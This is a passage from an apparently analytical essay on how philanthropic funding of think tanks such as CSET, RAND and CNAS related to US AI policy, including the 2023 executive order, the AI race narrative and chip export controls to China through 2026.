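Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, sat at the same table as Alstott and disagreed with him. Murdick (2023) wrote that recent coverage of chatbots and pandemics "may exaggerate the threat", since anyone can already learn laboratory techniques from YouTube or order a high-school kit for engineering bacteria. He thought attackers mainly lacked materials, above all custom DNA, which companies sold by mail without any duty to screen the orders. If he was right, the government could do more good by regulating DNA suppliers, whereas it would need some control over AI models if attackers mainly lacked information.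 Both men wanted mandatory screening of DNA orders, but only Alstott asked for the power to hold back a model.

Murdick was also much less worried about superintelligent machines. He told the senators that such systems do not exist and that nobody really knows how to build them, so researchers should watch for signs of them while Congress dealt with crime, disinformation and the reporting of AI incidents. The licences he mentioned were for users, like driving licences. He doubted that large language models mattered much to competition with China, because the Communist Party would not want a chatbot that might discuss Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's later success has made that judgement look wrong, but one would hardly expect it from the head of a centre paid to promote either fear of catastrophe or rivalry with China.

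Senator Mitt Romney's remark that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul" is weaker evidence that Alstott's message was persuasive than Politico claimed. The full transcript, in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that Romney had said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI before any witness spoke. He had also mentioned suggestions from others to test new models before release and track where powerful chips go. Hassan had opened by warning that AI might help terrorists make unconventional weapons. The senators could have got these ideas from Alstott's plan, which he had given to staff of both parties, or from the many other briefings that Romney said senators were getting.

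Extinction hardly figured in any of this. Alstott's prepared testimony does not mention it. The closest he came was listing "progressively more general intelligence" as a danger alongside biological, cyber and nuclear weapons. In June, Matheny had asked for research on designing AI agents that would keep to a set of values in all situations, which is a concern of people worried about losing control of AI, but this was one part of one of his five recommendations. In April, Matheny (2023) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that what kept him up at night was new cyber and biological weapons without reliable defences, and that the models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

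A senator who thought runaway AI impossible could still have accepted all six of Alstott's recommendations, because terrorism and theft justify reporting, security, testing and DNA screening. Fear of runaway AI alone would have given no reason to regulate gene synthesis, and the testimony contained little to support the other recommendations on that ground.

Security officials had cared about these dangers for decades. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a former Pentagon official and the hearing's other witness, said that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained scientists, though its attacks failed. He thought cheap gene editing had made such weapons even easier to develop. Alstott and Matheny had both worked at IARPA, the intelligence research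 agency, where Alstott's work included AI and biosecurity.

They may still have feared extinction and chosen arguments that suited their audience. Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, and Matheny had written about human extinction in 2007. Alstott's private plan would be better evidence, but Politico quoted only a few words of it, and "constrain the proliferation" could equally reflect a worry about theft or about runaway AI.

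### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six weeks after that hearing. Section 4 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to report to the government if they were developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people make weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

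Those companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The table compares the order with Alstott's September testimony.

| Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check customers | Report clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second; start work on a rule for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
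| Require security against theft for models above 10²⁶ operations | Report the security measures in place, above the same threshold |
| Independent assessment, with power to hold a model back | Report test results, with no power to stop a release |
| A safe harbour where companies can share safety problems | No general scheme of this kind |
| Identity checks on customers of gene synthesis companies | A screening framework for sellers, which researchers with federal funding must use |
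| Screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length specified |

The match on the main threshold is exact, and both Matheny and Alstott had given the figure of 10²⁶ to Congress beforehand. On clusters the order was much looser. A leading chip of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic most often used for training, so Alstott's threshold works out at

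10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second,

a tenth of the order's. Matheny's 1,000 chips would have come to a hundredth of it. The biggest difference is over release, because the government would learn what the tests had found but could not act on it by blocking the model. Biden could demand information under an existing law, but a licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new one.

Others had also proposed reporting. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had urged countries to start by registering the most sophisticated generative models, because only the companies knew what they were building. Carnegie had some connection to the foundation, since Open Philanthropy had paid for two technology fellows there the year before. Still, RAND did not invent the idea, and its influence is easier to see in the numbers and the wording.

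### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Politico, RAND staff, including a senior information scientist (Alstott's title), had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duty.

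Both descriptions could be accurate, because officials may receive a long draft and treat it as a first suggestion. Comparing RAND's drafts with the final text would show how much of them officials kept. Even on RAND's account, the link is more direct than any in the history of the chip controls. Buchanan and Khan worked for the government when they shaped the controls, whereas Alstott and his colleagues were on RAND's staff. The White House had an obvious reason to ask Alstott, who had worked there as a director at the National Security Council and an assistant director in the science office.

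The effect of the foundation's money is less clear. Cruz noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, but he did not show that any of it paid for the drafting. RAND denies that the gifts affected its recommendations. The money may have mattered mainly by letting Matheny employ people on AI policy without a government client to pay for them. White House officials could have asked Alstott for a draft wherever he worked, but he would have had less time to write one.

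Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. It covered most of the same subjects but left out the safe harbour and the power to stop a release. He also said the reporting duty covered every company that was even considering an AI model, but the threshold was above any model that Alstott knew of. And he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it is not. His main complaint, unlike Politico's, was about censorship. He connected the order to RAND's earlier research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, and feared that officials would use safety standards to decide what Americans could read.

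### The House Science Committee's letter

The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, a large role in testing AI. In November 2023 NIST announced a new AI Safety Institute. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, led by its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director. They asked how the institute would award research money and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

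DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as expressing concern that research from groups like RAND would shape NIST's work. The signatories' own summary, published by Valerie Foushee's office as *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), is about care in awarding research funds. The two readings are compatible, since RAND was an obvious candidate for such money and Politico's report on the order came out the day after the letter. But the letter's demand for open competition does not show that RAND had done anything improper.

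The signatories did not want to close the institute. Ten weeks later three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined other members in asking for another $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), published by Stevens's office. The committee later approved a bill to set up a federal centre for evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, Tech Policy Press reported. RAND may have helped persuade the government to test advanced AI, and these lawmakers agreed with that goal but questioned who would be paid to carry it out.

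### What became of the proposals

Congress never passed a licensing law, as Romney had predicted at the September hearing. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to write a bill covering each stage of AI development, and said "It is just not going to happen". In 2024 RAND researchers writing about AI and misinformation warned that a new president could overturn the executive order, and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he returned to office (Fortune, 2025), ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

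The institute at NIST, which grew out of worries about unsafe models, survived the order that created it, but some lawmakers wanted to give it another purpose. In May 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role so that it could confront the threat from Chinese AI (House China Committee, 2025). Critics of the hawkish think tanks might see this as the pattern they describe, although here members of Congress proposed the change.

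The US came closest to requiring government approval of new models in May 2026, under an administration whose officials mock the people who first lobbied for it. According to Encode, an advocacy group, the White House was considering an order that would require government testing and approval before release. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Officials were then meeting AI companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming cyberattack abilities. So the prospect of a dangerous model could lead a government to the idea without any think tank's help, although RAND's version had been circulating for three years by then.

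The administration quickly retreated, as the Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) complained in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had both lobbied the president not to sign. The order he did sign, on 2 June, promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector", according to the text reproduced by CNAS (2026). It proposes an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the law firm Crowell describes as voluntary.

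## Comparison with groups that had other funders

If grants made CSET and CNAS hawkish on China, organisations with other funders should be less hawkish. Yet in November 2024 a commission funded by Congress called for a government crash programme to build AGI before China, which none of the sampled publications from CSET, RAND or CNAS had proposed.

### A congressional commission and Eric Schmidt's project

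Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect American security. The commission's 2024 report urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Someone afraid of losing control of AI has much more reason to oppose this plan to speed America up than CSET's earlier aim of slowing China down.

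The commission made little effort to show that a race was under way. Its report is nearly 800 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending the programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report offers no evidence for that. It also defines AGI in two incompatible ways, as a system at least as good as people and as one that beats the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build. This suggests that the idea did not come from the commission's own research.

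The recommendation probably didn't come from CSET either, which neither clearly supported nor clearly opposed a race in its two appearances before the commission. Silicon Valley is a more likely source. Transformer describes Helberg as an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. Five months before the report, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a widely read essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of chips and power stations to beat China. But these links are no stronger evidence than the ones Jacob Davis used against CSET in Jacobin. The commission's job is to look for dangers from China, so it might have reached the same recommendation on its own.

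The other comparison is the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded and funded in 2021 to carry on the work of the National Security Commission on AI after it closed. Its mission is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technologies, and Transformer lists it with CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. So a second billionaire was paying for work on technological rivalry with China at the same time as Moskovitz, for reasons with no obvious link to effective altruism.

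Schmidt's own position is harder to label. He was a leading advocate of outcompeting China, but in March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The paper argued against the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI, partly on the grounds that China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Open Philanthropy had funded Hendrycks's centre, however, so Schmidt's caution can't be attributed entirely to people outside the foundation's influence.

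### Think tanks with many donors

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, publishes work at least as hawkish in tone as CSET's. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a House hearing at which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said America must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another Washington policy group, told the same hearing that the stakes could not be higher. The writer presents both remarks as critically important.

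In July, Rosen (2026) went further in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* and called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in American arguments over data centres. He relied on a report in which OpenAI said that people in China had used its models in apparent influence operations. The report is evidence that somebody tried to sway the debate, but not that they succeeded, and OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it needs the data centres.

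The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, is harder to place. Its *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* accepts in its title that there is a race, but blames poorly communicated export controls for driving other countries to push American companies out. So R Street uses the hawks' language but dislikes how Washington carried out their best-known policy. CSIS, a centrist think tank, had likewise warned in 2020 against overly broad chip restrictions.

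All three institutes have many donors. The foundation may be or have been one of them, since it has paid for fellows at other mainstream think tanks, but this is unconfirmed. A small grant for work on another subject would hardly affect the comparison, but a grant for AI work would undermine it. The commission is a better comparison because Congress funds it.

### How technology companies used the race story

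Companies had used the idea that China was racing to build AGI long before the commission did. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of government dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Altman's claim is part of a history that *When the Chips Are Down* examines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors posted the unpublished paper in April 2026. One of the four had previewed it in Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving and edited by another of the four, Shakeel Hashim. According to the preview, the paper traces how companies used the race story from 2017 onwards to win a range of policies. The preview sets executives' speeches, advertisements and testimony beside the contracts and rules they were seeking.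 This is closer to a historian's method than to the counting in the studies of the AI Action Plan replies.

Companies drew opposite policy conclusions from the same story, which is the finding most relevant to the charge that effective-altruist money pushed think tanks toward China hawkishness. The examples in the table come from the preview.

| Company | What it said | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
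| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, in 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| Anthropic | China could surpass America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip export controls |
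| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip export controls |
| OpenAI, in 2025 | Democratic AI must prevail over the Communist Party's | More data centres, more government purchases, fewer copyright limits on training |

Some of these companies did well in this period. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The companies therefore had an interest in the story, but that doesn't show the story won them the contracts, because a military that wanted AI would have bought it from somebody anyway.

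The industry has most consistently asked for less regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, including the head of a trade association and a lobbyist, said the ban would help America in the AI race. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race that year. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million, to back candidates who shared their view of AI and to oppose policies that might help China. Their version of hawkishness seeks American dominance by leaving American companies alone, and is meant to prevent measures such as the licences for powerful AI that people in the foundation's network favoured.

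The preview has an obvious weakness as evidence about the foundation, whose grantees look less responsible for the race story if companies invented it. But the preview does name CSET and RAND, and others have described the industry's part. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that people with industry motives have used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the national security framing in their replies to the government's 2025 request for advice. Hashim's remark in Responsible Statecraft that lobbyists raise China "because it works" is not separate confirmation, since he helped write the study.

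It is less clear whether companies started the story or merely exploited it. A 2025 review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks concluded that talk of an "AI cold war" comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. It treats the profits of technology firms and defence contractors as one of several objections that critics raise. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) similarly says the drive to stay ahead of China gave large companies another rhetorical tool. Politicians needed little prompting to make the argument themselves. At Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI built on American values could guard against the spread of the "Chinese system", according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

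The foundation's money was not necessary for race framing, since companies, officials and a congressional commission all talked of a race without its help. The money may still have favoured one kind of hawkishness over another. In the table, only Anthropic wants to deny China chips, and it is the company closest to the foundation. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. But others also supported denying China chips, including Schmidt's national commission, and CNAS did so before it received its large grants.

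### The same money spent on dialogue

The foundation also funded work that leans the other way, and three cases are on record. It gave $101,187 for the CNAS working group on military AI, and its gifts, along with those of other donors, helped pay for RAND's paper on verifying international agreements. Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is its main funder but doesn't disclose the amount, published the argument that the race story rests on a misreading of China and could be self-fulfilling.

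RAND has also published opposing views on the race itself. Its 2025 collection on AI and international security includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how speeding up AGI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, and one by James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war. Rendall and colleagues summarise Fearon's view as being that ordinary countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the first country to build AGI could not simply disarm its rivals, and winning the race would be worth less than supporters of the race believe.

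Some of the best-known sceptics of the race work at think tanks with looser ties to the foundation. Chan, a Brookings fellow, told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers and companies were running several AI races and focusing less on AGI than on goals such as efficient models. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie warned in Transformer that the longer Washington repeats its story about a Chinese race to AGI, the less realistic its picture of China becomes. The foundation paid for fellows at both institutions in 2022, but this is not evidence that it paid for either man's work.

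A funder that fears catastrophe but doesn't know which policy makes it less likely would probably have a mixed portfolio. It might pay some people to study how to keep chips from China and others to study how to strike a deal with it, much as Muehlhauser saw both pros and cons in the controls. The foundation's mixed portfolio is therefore evidence that it didn't set out to buy hawkishness. The mix is weaker evidence about how the grants affected think tanks, for two reasons.

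The sums are very unequal. CSET's three large grants came to $101.92 million, so they were

101.92 ÷ 0.101 ≈ 1,000

times the size of the grant for the working group. CSET spent much of its money on work that was not hawkish, but if only a tenth of it went to research on denying China chips, that would still be a hundred times the cost of the dialogue. The comparison is rough, because meetings are cheap and the RAND and Transformer figures are missing. It does mean that one or two dialogue projects can't cancel out a centre.

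Washington also receives the two kinds of work differently. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on a Capitol Hill panel in 2026 to ask for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of schmoozing with Chinese officials. A paper on weakening China's chip industry probably finds readers in government more easily than one on verifying a treaty with Beijing. A funder could therefore divide its money evenly between the two kinds of work and still have a hawkish effect. Demand in Washington would then explain that effect better than the funder's intentions, though the funder could have foreseen it.

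### Who else raised the fear of catastrophe

Security scholars were writing about AI and nuclear war before CSET opened. In 2018 Michael Horowitz considered how governments might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had set a precedent with its partly automatic "dead hand" system. The same year Kenneth Payne argued that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Rendall and colleagues draw on both. The danger in these works is a war that machines help people start, which would be catastrophic but is different from the runaway AI that critics of the foundation have in mind.

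Fear of AI escaping human control was much rarer in this field. Rendall and colleagues write that scholars of international relations have looked "overwhelmingly" at narrow AI, meaning systems limited to particular tasks, which they consider a serious omission. They think a race to AGI carries the old dangers of being overtaken and of provoking a war, as well as the new danger that nobody will control the winner's AGI. They conclude that the United States should put safety first, on its own and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race.

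They cite the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who founded Giving What We Can, on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They also cite critics who doubt that it will happen. Security scholars can pick up the movement's ideas by reading, without receiving a grant. This gives some support to the charge that effective altruist thinking spreads fear of AI catastrophe, but none to the charge that money paid to think tanks does so.

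Think tanks with broader funding have mostly rejected or changed the idea of AI catastrophe. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the claim that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it with the failed famine predictions of the 1960s. But another CSIS analyst, Gregory Allen, took catastrophic risk seriously and warned the Senate about biological weapons in 2023.

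At the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. He is alarmed and is not generally seen as an effective altruist, but it is unconfirmed whether the foundation supports his project.

By January 2026 the vocabulary had reached the Pentagon, where Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to argue for speed. He said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security News Wire. Effective altruists disagree about the same comparison, between the risk of losing to China and the risk of losing control of AI.

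The comparison therefore supports the claim that the money pushed think tanks toward fear of AI catastrophe more than the claim that it pushed them toward hawkishness on China. Groups without the foundation's money talk about rivalry with China at least as much as the funded think tanks do, but they talk less about losing control of AI. That difference is small, because at most two of the sixteen sampled publications from CSET, RAND and CNAS presented loss of control as a main danger.

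### Limits of the comparison

One commission, one billionaire's project, three think tanks and a handful of companies are not a representative sample. Strongly worded statements about China are also the easiest to find, so the groups with other funders may look more hawkish than they are.

A larger sample would still leave a difficulty, because the groups influence one another. Suppose someone measured how often funded and unfunded groups recommend measures against China. The difference would combine three things:

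observed gap = effect on the funded groups − effect that spread to the others + gap that existed beforehand.

If grants raised the share of hawkish publications by 20 percentage points at funded think tanks, and the ideas of those think tanks then raised it by 15 points everywhere else, the observed gap would be only 5 points. The comparison would therefore greatly understate the grants' effect on the whole debate. This is plausible because Matheny sat on Schmidt's national commission and CSET testified to the commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

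The comparison can also overstate the effect of the grants. If the foundation chose think tanks that were already 20 points more hawkish, the gap would be 20 points even though the grants had changed nothing. This is hard to rule out when a funder picks recipients for their judgement. Overlapping donors make the comparison less clear too. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, the year Altman made his pitch to the intelligence officials, so even OpenAI was not wholly outside the network. The grant is a poor explanation for the pitch, though, since Karnofsky thought racing should be avoided.

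Studying RAND could avoid some of these problems. It received its first gift for AI work from the foundation in April 2023, long after it had begun publishing on the subject. Someone could measure how its AI papers changed between 2019 and 2026 and subtract the change at a similar think tank whose donors stayed the same. This would remove the effect of ChatGPT, which reached both at once, but not the effect of Matheny's arrival at RAND in 2022.

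## How positions held when Washington eased chip sales to China

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, CSET and CNAS both recommended export controls. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get the best American hardware. Four months later President Trump began allowing sales of some advanced chips, so anyone who still wanted tight controls had to oppose him. If the funded analysts had backed controls mainly to please officials, they would likely have gone quiet at that point.

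### The sales and the bills

The dispute began with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay just within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in the spring of 2025 and reversed the decision in July. WorldECR's *US lawmakers, former officials slam Trump’s use of AI chip controls* (2025) reports a three-month gap, which implies a ban in April, but The Hill dates the ban to May. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations over China's rare earth shipments, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

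Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Lutnick made the same case more crudely on television, speaking of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to China. Nvidia had to ship it through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department then approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies by May 2026, according to records released by a House committee chairman and summarised in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm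 Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). But around 600,000 H200s got no further than Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

Congress tried to reverse the policy through the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers attach many other measures because it has passed every year for half a century. The first attempt was Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed as part of its defence bill on 9 October 2025, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the act removed from the final text. In July 2026 senators moved to put three more bills into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat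 to global supply chains*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed, agreed to keep them in, according to Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The descriptions in the table come from Eastland and, for the GAIN AI Act, from Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
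|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other listed countries | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of such chips abroad | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote |
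| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote |
| Match Act | Negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose American controls on their companies | In the defence bill, awaiting a vote, with a ban on servicing existing machines softened to a permit requirement |

Two events unrelated to think tanks helped the 2026 bills. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. That month, Huang briefly lost his job after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China, a claim Beijing rejects. Sponsors of all three bills used the scandal to press for them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But support was already broad. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee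 had voted 42–2 for its version of the AI Overwatch Act, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

By then parts of the administration also wanted tighter rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries, partly to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power there. An unusual note in the rule credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, according to wallstreet:online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had recently complained that Lutnick's department was holding back stricter controls.

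### The letter to Lutnick

On 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, twenty people with backgrounds in national security and technology policy wrote to Lutnick asking him to block them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group led by the former Pentagon official Brad Carson, organised and published the letter.

Only one signatory, Liza Tobin of CNAS, listed an affiliation with one of the three main funded think tanks. Tim Fist signed from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that analysed the replies to the AI Action Plan. IFP may also count as a funded group, depending on its donors, whom the letter does not list. Even with IFP included, the funded groups would account for only two of the twenty signatures.

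Most of the other signatories were security officials from earlier administrations or conservatives with their own reasons to distrust China. Matt Pottinger helped run China policy in Trump's first White House and started there before CSET opened. Two signatories came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and one from the Hudson Institute, both well-known hawkish think tanks. Another, Michael Brown, came from ITIF, which in 2020 opposed controls that America imposed without its allies. So the protest would have gone ahead without anyone from CNAS or IFP, although it would have lost some technical support.

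The letter opened by arguing that Nvidia's H20, which was built for inference, was better at it than the H100, a chip Washington barred from sale to China. Inference is the work a trained model does when it answers a question, and newer AI systems improve partly by doing more of it. In support, the letter cited a study that Fist and two IFP colleagues had published that April, about three months before Trump allowed the sales. Fist signed the letter, although an analyst who wanted to stay on good terms with the White House could easily have let the study drop.

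The signatories then argued that every H20 uses components and factory capacity that could go into the better Blackwell chips American companies were waiting for, and Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. They also expected the Chinese army to use the chips and the models built on them, because Beijing requires civilian technology to serve military ends. Finally, they warned that allies would take the reversal as a sign of weak resolve, and that other countries subject to chip licensing might ask for the same concession.

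None of this concerns an AI escaping human control or helping terrorists. The scarcity argument is awkward for anyone who fears runaway AI, because following it would send more chips to the American companies building the most advanced systems. Brad Carson made the argument in supporting the GAIN AI Act, saying that every advanced chip sold abroad was one America could not use to "accelerate American R&D and economic growth", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*. Even the policy lead of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a centre concerned about human extinction, described the act to Transformer as "America First, for AI".

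### Where fear of AI did support the controls

The clearest argument based on the dangers of AI came from outside the think tanks. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a writer who identifies with the AI safety movement, responded to the claim that safety rules would let China win the AI race. It compared how much such rules would set the US back with how much selling chips would.

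He assumed that America had about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety rules would raise the cost of training a model by 1–2%. At the higher figure, the advantage would shrink only to

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Chip sales would damage America's lead over China far more than safety rules would, according to IFP's projections for 2026. America would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year without chip smuggling, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington approved sales of the chips then under discussion, America would add only about twice as much. The author concluded that people who opposed safety rules in order to beat China, but favoured selling it chips, had their priorities backwards.

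His arithmetic is a good reply to the claim that safety rules would make America lose the race, but it overstates the actual effect of the sales. IFP's lowest figure assumes that China takes the chips, and Beijing refused many of them. The 1–2% estimate also covers only modest rules: the state and federal bills then under discussion, and a likely next round requiring outside audits and location checks on chips. A licence that let the government hold back a finished model, as Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023, could delay a company by months, which a percentage of its training budget would not capture.

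The post is also a good example of the reasoning that Jacob Davis had attributed to effective altruists. Its author wrote that anyone who appreciates what a superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let it "fall into the hands of dictators". His fear of powerful AI led him to want China held back. He mentioned, with apparent approval, a Washington Examiner article that credited effective altruists with some of the strongest bills for preserving America's lead. But he was writing for himself, not for CSET or CNAS, and he thought the lead was useful partly because it gave America time for safety rules.

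The two concerns overlap most in the Chip Security Act. Location tracking would help officials catch smugglers, which is the reason its sponsors give. The blog's author pointed out that it would also help inspectors check whether a country was keeping to an agreed pause in AI development. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's AI policy grants, had included chip security features in his 2023 list of ideas for reducing existential risk. His list makes it likely that safety researchers helped develop the idea, but not that they got it into the bill, because actual smuggling gave lawmakers enough reason to include it.

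### Nvidia's "doomers" and the case for selling

Nvidia responded to the GAIN AI Act by attacking the people it thought were behind the bill. The New York Times (2025) reported in September that the company was calling the Republican proposal a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia also used the phrase "doomer science fiction" about the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden measure that limited chip sales to most of the world. Banks, the bill's sponsor, said on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies.

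The company had a great deal of money at stake. The New York Times put its possible AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the three months to late October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A full year at that rate would come to

4 × $2.4 billion = $9.6 billion,

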